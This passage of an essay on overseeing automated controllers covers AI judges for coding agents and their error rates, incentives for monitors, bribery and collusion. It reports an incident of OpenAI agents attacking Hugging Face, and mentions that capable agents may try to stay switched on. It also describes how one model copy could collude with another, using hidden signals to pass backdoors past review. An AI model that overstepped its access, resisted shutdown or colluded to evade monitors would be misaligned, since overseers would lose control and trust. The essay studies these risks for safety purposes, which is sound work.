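for every $x$. Everything the regulator believes possible has to be acceptable. The beliefs have to fit how the regulator changes in response to its sensor, but $\phi$ has no such condition to meet. One observer could interpret the thermostat as trying to keep people comfortable, and another could interpret it as trying to keep a box of chocolates below 28 degrees. The thermostat has the same beliefs on both interpretations.

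So having a model doesn't entail having aims, and a controller's need for a model of what it controls doesn't by itself show that it must be an agent. This slightly helps the case for a predictor like Scientist AI, but since the observer supplies the goals, the framework can't show that a system has none. Theorems about regulators don't settle whether an AI judge would bias a verdict to bring about some result, because that depends on how its developers trained it.

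### Violations that the controller cannot see

A controller that knows what counts as a violation may still fail to detect one. *Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith of how different fields check compliance, distinguishes monitors that make mistakes from monitors that are accurate but can observe only part of what happens. It relates norm monitoring to control theory, where a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. A second opinion may help a monitor that misreads evidence, but not one that lacks it.

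One remedy is to choose a rule that the available sensors can check. For example, when a monitor can't detect leaks, engineers forbid all messages after a file has been read. *Enforceable Social Laws* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) treats choosing a law and choosing a system to enforce it as separate problems, and covers the case where the monitor can't observe everything.

A controller can also look for indirect signs of a violation. Dastani and colleagues describe two ways computer security specialists detect intruders. Misuse detection searches for traces of known attacks, so it requires knowledge of past violations and can miss new kinds. Anomaly detection searches for departures from normal behaviour. It requires knowledge of what is normal, and it can flag an employee who is only working late.

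If checks are possible but expensive, a controller can check some cases at random and rely on deterrence. Suppose it checks a share $p$ of all cases and charges a fine $F$ when it finds a violation. Suppose also that it misses a share $m$ of the violations it checks and wrongly fines a share $f$ of the innocent cases it checks. An agent that cares only about money will comply if

$$p\,(1-m-f)\,F \;\geq\; g$$

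where $g$ is what it gains by breaking the rule. To deter a gain of \$10, an inspector who checks one case in 20 and never makes a mistake needs a fine of \$200. If the inspector misses half the violations and fines 4% of innocent cases, the fine has to be about \$435. Higher fines can make up for missed violations, but they also make each mistaken fine worse.

Deterrence fails if the controller can never observe the violation, since $p$ is then zero, or if agents don't mind the penalty. It also works unevenly across the four kinds of disobedience that Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish. A taxi speeds to save time partly because it is unlikely to be seen, but the activists who post banned images and the car owner who is showing off want to be seen. A controller that is poor at detecting violations will therefore catch protesters and show-offs more easily than ordinary offenders, and its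 records may give a false picture of who breaks the rules.

### Running the action first

With software, a controller can sometimes get the missing evidence by running an action where it can be undone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, apply this to coding agents, which write and run programs for a user. In their example, the user asks the agent to remove a project's temporary files and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The command's effect depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes only the temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. An approver that sees only the command can't tell the two cases apart, so it can get both right only by luck.

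Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command in the workspace with the network disconnected, and records what happens. It then condenses the record into a short report, and a language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the copy and gives the agent a reason. In one case, the command ran a script that was supposed to check which other software a project needed. The script read the project's password file and then tried to contact outside servers. Caper cut the record from 165 kilobytes to a 3.4-kilobyte report that still included both actions, and the model blocked the command.

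Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, in which an ordinary request can lead to harm such as leaked credentials or deleted data. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. They also built a test of 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that had the same files, request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the others, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The second test favours a system that observes effects, because Wu and colleagues hid the harm where a system couldn't find it by reading the command. The SABER result is better evidence of what to expect elsewhere, although each system attempted each task only once.

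When Wu and colleagues gave the approver the predicted effects of commands, harm fell but false blocking did not. Giving it the observed effects reduced both. The improvement came from better evidence, which Caper gathers by running every command in the same way. It never chooses what to investigate, so at least some of an investigator's work can be done without an agent. Nobody can undo an email, so Caper can show only that a command tried to contact the outside world. It also still needs a language model to judge whether the user wanted the effects, since one user may ask for the deletion of files that another needs.

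### How well language models detect violations

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models on 80 short stories about a family of four. Each story listed 6 to 30 events, such as "Emily moved the tomato to the white crate", and the models had to decide, for each of ten household rules, whether the family had broken it. One rule was that fruit and vegetables other than bananas belong in the refrigerator. Three people also judged each story, and the researchers took the majority's answer as correct.

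ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%. These figures overstate how well the models recognised violations. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations but raised a false alarm in only 4% of the cases without one. Given its 86% agreement overall, only about a fifth of the cases can have been violations. A program that always answered "no violation" would therefore have been right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as Mixtral and far more often than Llama 2. Part of the problem was that the researchers counted the answer "cannot be determined" as "no violation".

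The mistakes show how much ordinary knowledge even household rules require. One rule banned fruit and vegetables containing citric acid, so a model had to know which ones contain it. Another barred the children from crawl spaces, and Llama 2 sometimes assumed that rooms such as the kitchen had them. The researchers also had to tell the models that nobody else was in the house and that events not in the story hadn't happened. ChatGPT-4 was right about 90% of the time on prohibitions but 83% on obligations, perhaps because a failure to act is harder to notice than a forbidden act.

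Those models are now old, and a follow-up by Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five somewhat newer ones on 30 written stories and 30 comic strips about everyday norms, such as queueing and not littering. On the written stories, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. All five models did worse on the comic strips, which is a concern for robots that must recognise violations by sight. The models also had trouble with complex norms. In some stories, a bystander scolded a person for littering and then scolded others for not speaking up, and one question was whether anybody had punished people for failing to punish. A controller that supervises other controllers has to make the same judgement. GPT-4o's scores may be inflated, since it also wrote the stories and drew the comic strips.

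### Reviewers of coding agents

Two AI companies have published error rates for AI judges they use in practice. By default, coding agents used to ask their users before doing anything risky, and users grew tired of clicking "approve". Both companies now let an AI judge answer instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the judge for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Simple rules first let through actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files. A language model then examines the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons more carefully about the same evidence. The model sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. This also removes some evidence,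 so if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

OpenAI's version is part of its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that the agent mostly works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions can do little harm. When it proposes an action outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effects. Both companies' systems read a proposed action and return a verdict, but Anthropic calls its system a classifier and OpenAI calls its own an agent.

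Outsiders have tested Claude Code's judge on harder cases. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on the technology site besthub.dev, describes a test that used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, such as cleaning up a project's branches when it was unclear which ones the user meant. An AI model, with some human checking, labelled which of the agent's 253 actions went too far. The report is second-hand, and the labels came largely from a model made by Anthropic, which also makes Claude Code.

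| Judge | Cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage only | 10,000 real actions; 52 real actions that went too far | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Anthropic, both stages | The same | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Not applicable | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests that users had approved; invented actions that went too far | 0.9% | 9.7% |
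| Outside test reported by besthub.dev | 253 actions in ambiguous scenarios | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The miss rate for Claude Code's judge ranges from 5.7% to 81%, partly because an attempt to send passwords to a stranger is much easier to recognise than the deletion of a branch that the user might have meant. Some of the misses in the outside test also never reached the language model, because the simple rules had already let them through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain too, since it is based on about nine misses out of 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

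Anthropic examined these misses and found that in most of them the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the judge took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. More knowledge about dangerous commands wouldn't have helped. The judge had to determine what a few vague words covered, which is the problem Hart and Fuller discussed.

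Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared the judge with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, showed each of them one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the judge blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and the company had an interest in the result. Even so, a gap this large weakens the assumption that a controller with human understanding will use it.

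The same announcement describes Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote attacks to get past the judge. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. As with Caper, better evidence reduced mistakes. The judge's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

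### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible. But it is a share of the innocent actions, and if nearly all actions are innocent, a small share of them can outnumber all the violations. Let $v$ be the share of actions that are violations, and let $m$ and $f$ again be the rates of misses and false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{v\,(1-m)}{v\,(1-m) + (1-v)\,f}$$

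Suppose a coding agent takes a million actions, and a judge with Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4% reviews them all:

| Violations | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (10,000) | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 (1,000) | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 (100) | 83 | About 4,000 | 2% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are fewer and fewer violations to catch. Once violations are rarer than about 1 in 210, most alarms are false.

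OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and the judge refused 7. If the judge refuses 0.9% of the requests that users would have approved, 720 such requests would produce six or seven refusals. So users could have approved nearly all the actions that the judge refused. Those refusals weren't necessarily mistakes, because users approve almost everything.

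A judge that is usually wrong when it raises an alarm can still be useful if its alarms cause little disruption. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an innocent session of 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If each alarm ended the session, the system would be impractical for long tasks. In Claude Code, the agent instead receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. The system involves the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals.

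If one in 1,000 actions is a violation and every alarm leads to a fine, about five out of six fines are imposed on the innocent. A controller that punishes therefore needs a second check before it acts. Anthropic's second stage is such a check. At the same violation rate, the first stage alone would catch 934 violations but raise about 85,000 false alarms. The second stage removes over 95% of those false alarms but lets 104 more violations through.

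Another check with the same error rates would do better still if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. It would keep about 689 of the 830 correct alarms and only about 16 of the 3,996 false ones. But if it made the same mistakes as the first judge, it would keep all 3,996 false alarms. Two AI judges built on similar models and given the same record may well share mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the observed effects of the command or the user's answer to a question.

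## Who makes the controller do its job

A second check removes false alarms only if whoever is responsible actually does it. An inspector can sign the form without looking, and a reviewer paid by the case can approve everything. Institutions usually respond with rules for the controller. This leads to the enforcement regress, in which somebody has to enforce those rules too and may also need a controller.

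### How the regress arises

Grossi and colleagues express the regress as a formula for implementing a set of rules $X$:

$$\text{Implement}(X) = \text{Enforce}(X \setminus \text{Regiment}(X))$$

$\text{Regiment}(X)$ contains the rules in $X$ that need no further attention, either because nobody can break them or because a device responds to every violation. The backslash removes these rules from $X$. $\text{Enforce}$ then takes the remaining rules and adds rules for enforcing them, such as check norms and reaction norms, so implementing a set of rules produces another set of rules.

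Suppose a transplant organization has two rules. Staff must enter a patient's blood group before they allocate an organ, and they may not use racial data. The software won't continue without a blood group, so nobody has to enforce the first rule. To enforce the second, the organization adds a check norm for its inspectors and a reaction norm for the officials who impose fines. That makes three rules, and the inspectors and officials can break the two new ones. Applying the formula again adds a check norm and a reaction norm for each of those, which makes seven. If every new rule needs its own pair, the third round brings the total to 15 and the fourth to 31. Real institutions need fewer because one audit office can watch many officials, but someone still has to watch the audit office.

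The sequence ends if every rule at some level is either regimented, meaning that nobody can break it, or automatically enforced. In 2007, Grossi and colleagues' definition counted only regimented rules. Under that definition, the sequence never ends, even for chess with an automatic referee. Players can still make illegal moves, so the rule against them stays in the set and needs enforcement in every round. The later definition avoids this problem by also counting rules that a flawless referee enforces automatically.

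The 2007 paper also allows for a last level whose violations nobody punishes. A supreme court's rulings, for example, are final even if one of them violates a norm. This gives much less assurance than an automatic last level, where the controllers below know that neglect will have consequences. Without that, the sequence ends only because people stop adding levels. The judges may well follow the law out of conviction or concern for their reputation, but no further rule makes them do so. Grossi and colleagues think real human institutions are organised this way, and that having several levels of enforcement gives them flexibility and room to change. But they also think no designer of an electronic institution would accept rules that people could break without any reaction.

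### A game between the agent and its controller

Another way to make a controller do its job is to make the job worth doing. Grossi and colleagues show how this works in the block-moving example. The governed agent can comply or violate. The controller can respond correctly, by rewarding compliance and punishing violations, or do the opposite. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first and the controller's second:

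| | Controller responds correctly | Controller responds incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 1, 1 (agent rewarded) | 0, 0 (agent punished) |
| Agent violates | 0, 1 (agent punished) | 1, 0 (agent rewarded) |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. The controller gets 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, whatever the agent does, so it responds correctly. The agent then gets 1 for complying and 0 for violating, so it complies. In each of the other three combinations, at least one player would gain by switching, so compliance with correct enforcement is the only equilibrium, as Grossi and colleagues point out.

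In the table, the two choices are simultaneous. In the original example, the controller moves second and can plan a separate response to each of the agent's moves, which allows two more equilibria. In one, the agent complies, although the controller would have rewarded a violation too. In the other, the controller plans to punish the agent whatever it does, and the agent violates. The agent gets 0 either way, so it can't gain by complying, and the controller gets 1 for punishing a violation. But if the agent did comply, the controller would not carry out this plan, because it would get 1 for rewarding the agent and 0 for punishing it. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring every planned response to be in the player's interest when the time comes. An equilibrium that meets this requirement is called subgame-perfect, and the only one here is the one in which the agent complies and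 the controller enforces correctly.

The result depends entirely on the controller's payoffs, which Grossi and colleagues set to 0 wherever the controller breaks its own rules and 1 everywhere else. In a real institution, someone has to reward the controller for correct responses and withhold the reward for incorrect ones, which requires knowing whether the governed agent complied. Someone who could easily find that out would have little need for a controller.

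### Bribes

The table also gives the two players no way to make a deal. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared a Nobel prize for work on designing rules for self-interested people, discussed this kind of omission in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2008). He said that a designer has in mind a game with only legal moves, but the game people actually play includes illegal ones. His title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who describes friends advising a husband to lock up his wife and have her guarded. Juvenal answers that a clever wife will win over the guards first.

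Grossi and colleagues do not discuss bribery, but two more quantities are enough to add it to their game. Let $g$ be an extra gain that the agent gets from an unpunished violation, and let $b$ be a bribe that it pays the controller. When the agent violates and the controller lets it off in return for the bribe, the payoffs are

$$(1 + g - b,\; b)$$

The agent would get 1 by complying, so it gains from the deal if $g > b$. The controller would get 1 by punishing the violation, so it gains if $b > 1$. Corruption therefore pays both of them when

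$$g > b > 1$$

and a bribe of this size exists whenever $g$ is greater than 1.

Suppose an inspector earns \$1,000 for each correct report on a factory, and the factory would gain \$5,000 by dumping its waste in a river unpunished. Any bribe between \$1,000 and \$5,000 leaves both better off. The inspector's employer could prevent the deal by raising the payment above \$5,000. But the payment would have to exceed the largest gain any factory could make, and the employer would owe it for every correct report, including those on factories that would never offer a bribe.

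The factory also has to trust the inspector, because no court will enforce a bribe. If the factory pays in advance, the inspector can take the money and report the violation anyway, which yields $b + 1$. An inspector who cares only about money and never expects to see the factory again will do exactly that, so the factory won't pay. If they expect to meet again and again, the inspector has future bribes to lose. Let $\delta$ be the value today of \$1 at the next meeting, and suppose that after a betrayal the factory complies from then on and the inspector earns the ordinary 1. Keeping the bargain is at least as good as breaking it if

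$$\frac{b}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; b + 1 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which simplifies to $\delta b \geq 1$. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a bribe of about \$1,110 is enough. If it is 0.2, perhaps because the inspector will probably work elsewhere next time, the bribe must be at least \$5,000, which is the factory's entire extra gain. This is one reason to rotate inspectors, although a new inspector knows less about each factory.

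Adding levels of control makes corruption more expensive. Suppose a second controller always notices when the inspector lets a violation pass, and also earns 1 for responding correctly. The factory then has to pay each of them more than 1, so it needs a gain of more than 2. With $n$ such controllers, it needs more than $n$. However many controllers there are, a large enough gain would still cover the bribes. The calculation also assumes that each controller can see what the one below has done.

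### A last level that cannot disobey

Using a fixed mechanism as the last level avoids this problem, because a mechanism cannot be bribed. In 2007, Grossi and colleagues thought that one level of enforcement was enough for electronic institutions because designers could program faithful enforcers, but they warned that this might not last.

The assumption is already doubtful for AI judges, even those a company builds for itself. A programmer can read the code of an automatic chess referee to see what it will do after an illegal move, but the developers of an AI judge train it and then have to measure how often it enforces the rule, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their judges of coding agents.

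A fixed mechanism can still serve as the last level of control over the judge. In software, it can stop a command from running until the judge returns a verdict, which regiments the check norm. It can also block the command whenever the verdict is "block", which regiments the reaction norm. But it cannot ensure that the verdict is right unless it can recognise violations itself, and the institution uses a judge because a simple mechanism can't do that.

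Regimenting only some of the controller's duties can also encourage it to neglect the others. Grossi and colleagues imagine a system that automatically sanctions police officers who detect a speeding driver and don't issue a fine, but does nothing to officers who fail to check for speeding. They use the example to show how a violation can go unnoticed, but the system also gives officers who would rather not fine anyone a reason not to look. It could require officers to keep their speed cameras running, and a log could prove that they did, but the log would not show whether an officer had pointed the camera at an empty road.

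The last level also has to be safe from the people who can change it. If the governed agent can persuade a programmer to edit the mechanism, the programmer is the real last level. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes two kinds of constraint on rule-makers. The weaker kind covers what their rules should contain. A government that passes a law in breach of a human rights treaty has still made a law, although it may be punished for it. The stronger kind covers how and when they can change the rules, and a change that violates it has no effect. A minister who announces a new law without the required vote has not made one, because in King's terms a successful vote "counts as" enacting the law and an announcement does not.

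Constraints of the second kind work rather like regimentation, because the minister's attempt fails without anyone having to punish it. But they work only if other people treat the attempt as a failure. If the police enforce the announced law anyway, its invalidity does little to protect the people they arrest. Software has even less protection, because a computer runs edited code whether or not the editor had the authority to change it.

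King also shows that a program can do some of the work of a higher level. In his framework, lower institutions make concrete rules and higher ones impose abstract requirements on those rules. One of his cases has three levels: the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, its Data Retention Directive, and a set of regulations on data retention. The program checks whether the concrete rules, as applied in practice, violate the abstract ones. Another part of the framework searches for the smallest changes that would make an institution's rules compliant. Both could help a higher authority control what a lower one enacts, but only after somebody has written the law in a formal language and decided what its general terms cover.

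### Giving the controller a reason to act

If the last level can't be a mechanism, the institution can try to make honest work the controller's best choice. *Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) describes such a system, with three kinds of participant. Ordinary agents are subject to the norms. "Defender agents" have the duty to watch for violations and apply sanctions. Normative systems, which the paper also treats as autonomous agents, issue the norms and watch over the defenders.

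*Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, by Boella and van der Torre, describes how a central authority's threat influences ordinary members through a chain of predictions in a community where computer owners share their resources. Suppose a server's owner forbids members to store files larger than one gigabyte, and the central authority requires the owner to enforce this limit. A member who wants to store a larger file has to predict whether the owner will impose a sanction. That depends partly on what the owner expects the central authority to do, so the member also has to predict the owner's prediction. The reasoning stops at the central authority because, in the model, nobody watches it.

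The authority requires the owner to treat large files as violations and impose sanctions, not just announce the limit. An announcement would be easier to verify, but an owner could post the limit and never apply it. Boella and van der Torre also note that nobody can inspect the owner's goals directly, so the authority has to judge the owner by its behaviour.

Their chain can break in several places. Each participant reasons from what it thinks the next one can observe, so an owner who expects the authority not to notice a lapse has less reason to impose the sanction. The authority's sanction against the owner may also be too weak. In one of their examples, the authority requires an owner to give every member access to its server, but the owner knows from experience that a certain member could damage it. The authority can only threaten a sanction, such as excluding the owner from the community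 for a time, and the owner may prefer that to a damaged server. The owner may even be right to refuse, as in the cases where an agent breaks a rule for a good reason.

The model also assumes that each authority's reaction affects only the participant directly below it, so the central authority can't reward ordinary members for reporting a corrupt owner, although this is an obvious way to make bribery riskier. The model ends the regress by giving the central authority the goal of enforcing its policies. If it had a different goal, there would be nobody above it to correct this.

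The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a different incentive in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They consider two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. The number of crates in the truck doesn't show how hard each man lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do the work. The team can appoint a monitor, but the monitor may slack too. Competition for the monitor's job helps, but Alchian and Demsetz don't think it is enough. Their solution is to let the monitor keep whatever is left of the team's earnings after everyone else has been paid. The monitor can also hire and dismiss members of the team, and can sell the position. They regard this as the essence of the classical capitalist firm.

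The arrangement avoids the problem of who sets the controller's payoffs. Poor monitoring means fewer crates, and the monitor bears the loss, so nobody has to judge whether the monitor watched the workers properly. The regress therefore ends with the monitor.

But this works only if the controller's surplus rises with compliance. An owner who profits from hard work may also profit from ignoring a safety rule. Many controllers, such as courts and safety inspectors, produce nothing they could sell, so the obvious substitute is to let them keep the fines. If the controller in the game above gets only the fines, it earns more by punishing the agent than by rewarding it, whether or not the agent complied. The plan to punish everyone, which wasn't credible before, is now the controller's best choice. Since the agent gets 0 either way, it has no reason to comply.

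David Rahman addresses a harder case in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), where checking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. If the workers always work hard, the monitor can report "working hard" every day without checking and never be wrong. Accurate reports therefore don't show that the monitor is checking, and the better the workers behave, the less there is to gain by checking them.

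Rahman's solution is to plant violations. The employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to slack off, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The employer knows the right answer in these cases and so does not need a second monitor. Suppose each check costs the monitor $c$ in effort, a share $q$ of all cases are planted, and the reward for catching one is $w$. A monitor who would otherwise approve everything without looking will check if

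$$q\,w \;\geq\; c$$

If a check costs \$1 and one case in 100 is planted, the reward must be at least \$100. With one in 1,000, it must be at least \$1,000. A large enough reward therefore lets the employer plant very few violations, so the workers work hard nearly all the time. The employer also has to penalise false reports, or the monitor could collect every reward by always reporting a violation. Here too, the employer can compare the report with what it told the worker to do.

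Airports use a similar method when they send testers through security with fake weapons. Measuring a controller's error rate before it starts work shows what it can do, but planted cases give it a reason to keep doing its job, because any case might be a test.

Planted violations have to look like real ones. If fake weapons always come in the same brand of suitcase, screeners can catch every tester and ignore everyone else. An AI judge might similarly learn to tell test cases from real ones by details its developers overlooked. The worker can also tip off the monitor, who then collects the reward without checking anything and shares it with the worker. The employer, in turn, has a motive to keep the reward by denying that a case was planted. Depositing a sealed record of the planted cases with an honest third party in advance would prevent this.

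Rewarding an AI judge is also less straightforward than rewarding a person. If the judge misses planted violations, its developers can replace it or change its behaviour directly by retraining it. But the prospect of being replaced or retrained is an incentive only if the judge takes it into account when reaching verdicts. The kind of predictor that Bengio and his colleagues propose is designed not to do so, so the argument from incentives would not apply to it, and its developers would rely on how they trained it.

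### Controllers that check one another

An institution can also do without a last level by arranging its controllers in a circle. According to Grossi and colleagues, Boella and van der Torre argue that the regress of enforcers can end if the enforcers control each other and do not cooperate. The second condition matters even in a circle of two, because the controllers could agree to ignore each other's violations.

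Suppose two inspectors, Ana and Ben, can each be diligent or lax. Diligence costs 1 in effort. A diligent inspector always catches a lax colleague, who then pays a fine of 3. Ana's payoff comes first:

| | Ben is diligent | Ben is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is diligent | −1, −1 | −1, −3 |
| Ana is lax | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ana and Ben are both diligent, neither gains by becoming lax, because the fine is worse than the effort. If both are lax, neither gains by becoming diligent, because diligence takes effort and the colleague's fine goes to someone else. Both situations are equilibria, but Ana and Ben are better off when both are lax. They can get there without a secret agreement, as long as each expects the other not to look.

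A reward for exposing a colleague removes the bad equilibrium. If the reward is 2, a diligent inspector with a lax colleague earns 1 instead of losing 1, and diligence is the better choice whatever the other does. But Ana and Ben would still both be better off if neither worked, so they have a reason to collude. As with the factory's bribes, collusion is easier if they work together for years, since each can punish the other for breaking the agreement.

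Rewards for reports also encourage false ones. In two of the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, badly behaved agents used reports to get rid of their competitors. Someone who isn't one of the controllers therefore has to check the reports before the institution rewards them. Controllers may report too little if they depend on one another and too much if they compete.

Dividing power among several controllers makes collusion harder because a conspiracy needs more members. One controller might approve an action, a second carry it out and a third audit the records, as legislatures, governments and courts divide the powers of a state. Bribing the controller who carries out payments achieves little if someone else has to approve them. But dividing power causes delays, and each controller can obstruct the others for bad reasons as well as good ones.

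Several researchers have proposed such divisions for AI systems. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can avoid collusion even among very capable systems by using systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, limiting what they communicate to one another, and having some of them look for flaws in the others' work. Collusion requires each system to expect the others to cooperate, which is hard when they are unfamiliar and have different tasks. The argument is weaker if all the controllers are copies of one model, because each copy can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself.

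In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Ana and Ben could both benefit from being lax, but one debater's gain is the other's loss, so a debater who notices a false claim has a reason to expose it. This holds only if the systems care about nothing but winning. If both also wanted the judge to believe a certain falsehood, they could agree not to mention the evidence against it. The method also depends on a judge who can tell which debater is right.

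*AI Control* (2023), by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, considers a case where the controller is a copy of the system it controls. One copy of a capable model writes code, and another reviews it for backdoors, which are hidden flaws an attacker could exploit. The researchers assume that the model may be trying to get a backdoor past them, so the reviewing copy might deliberately approve the other copy's backdoors.

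One of their defences resembles Rahman's. If developers mix in code that they know contains backdoors, a reviewer that approves all backdoors will give itself away. To collude without being caught, it has to approve only the backdoors its partner wrote, which it must recognise by some sign, such as an unusual variable name. To remove such signs, developers can have a weaker model, which they trust not to collude, rewrite the code before the review. They still need the capable reviewer because the weaker model is not good enough to find subtle backdoors itself. The weaker model might also miss a sign that only the two copies would recognise.

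## Human authority and accountability

When one copy of a model reviews another copy's code, people still choose which weaker model to trust and decide what to do about a reviewer that fails. Amitai and Oren Etzioni think the enforcement regress should end with people. In Communications of the ACM, they proposed AI Guardians and asked who would guard the guardians. They answered that humans should have the "ultimate say" over every AI system, including those that oversee others, and that each system should have an off switch. They argue that because society will hold the people who build and use these systems responsible for them, those people should also have authority over them.

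### The final say and the off switch

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology), the Etzionis give two examples of this authority. People could shut down all autonomous weapons when the enemy surrenders, or let a driverless car speed when its passenger is seriously ill. In both cases, a person knows something that changes what the machine should do, and has time to act on it.

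But the Etzionis argue for guardians partly on the grounds that no person can follow a learning system in real time. They add that if a child ran into a weapon's target area, only an AI overseer could stop the mission quickly enough.

These claims are compatible up to a point. Anyone can stop an escalator without understanding its motor, and a company can forbid its agents to delete customer records without understanding how each agent learns. Knowing when to intervene is harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI only found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI presumably had the power to stop its agents from the start, but it didn't know for nine days that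 it needed to.

People can't look at everything either. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. A person who gave each one 30 seconds would need six hours, and the agents would have to wait. Examining a random sample afterwards is more practical, but the sample has to be large. If 1% of a judge's approvals are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a wrong one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. So people can find out that a controller is unreliable and replace it, even if they can't catch its individual mistakes in time.

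An off switch also depends on the system not interfering with it. If Bengio and his colleagues are right that a capable agent may try to stay switched on, people have to protect the switch from the system, for example by keeping it on hardware that the system can't reach. The Etzionis did not worry about such interference, because they held that machines have no goals or motivations of their own, however smart they become.

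The Etzionis allow for a third layer of AI overseers above the guardians and expect guardians to gain or lose a reputation as human auditors do, but they know of no way to build a perfect system. The R Street Institute's *Experts* quotes one of the Etzionis as calling an easy-to-find off switch "the best we can hope for".

The argument from responsibility also leaves out people who neither build nor use the system. A pedestrian cares how fast driverless cars go but has no say if authority belongs only to manufacturers and owners. Remarks in the R Street Institute's article suggest a reply. The legislature, which reflects everyone's values, sets the rules for most of the conduct people care about, such as stopping at stop signs. On this view, authority over a controller is divided among legislators, companies and users, each with different powers.

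### Four powers over a controller

Someone with the "ultimate say" over a controller might write its rules, set the threshold at which it acts, override one of its decisions, or replace it. Suppose a travel company runs coding agents on its customer database and has bought an AI judge to approve or block their commands. It might divide these powers as follows:

| Power | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
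| Writing the rules | "No agent may delete customer records without a backup" | The company's security staff, within the law. The judge's developer supplies default rules. |
| Setting the threshold | Block a command if the estimated risk is above 5% | The engineers who run the judge, or its developer if the setting is built in |
| Overriding a decision | Let a blocked deletion go ahead | The employee who gave the agent its task, or an engineer on duty |
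| Replacing the controller | Switch to another judge, or have this one retrained | The company's managers, though retraining may need the developer |

The person who handles an individual decision usually has the least power. An employee who overrides a refusal changes one result, but an engineer who raises the threshold from 5% to 10% may change thousands without anybody noticing. The engineer can even cancel a rule that the security staff wrote by setting the threshold so high that the judge never applies it.

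Human overrides also apply mostly to the judge's refusals. In Claude Code, for example, the system involves the user after repeated refusals, but a command the judge wrongly approves runs before anyone can object.

An AI company that uses its own judge on its internal agents holds all four powers. Outsiders then have no authority over the judge unless a law or agreement gives them some.

### Blame for failing to prevent an act

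Suppose the travel company's judge approves a command that deletes customer records with no backup. Everyone listed in the table can blame someone else. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) analyse a relevant kind of responsibility, which an agent has when it causes another agent to commit a violation. Lawyers call this secondary or accomplice responsibility.

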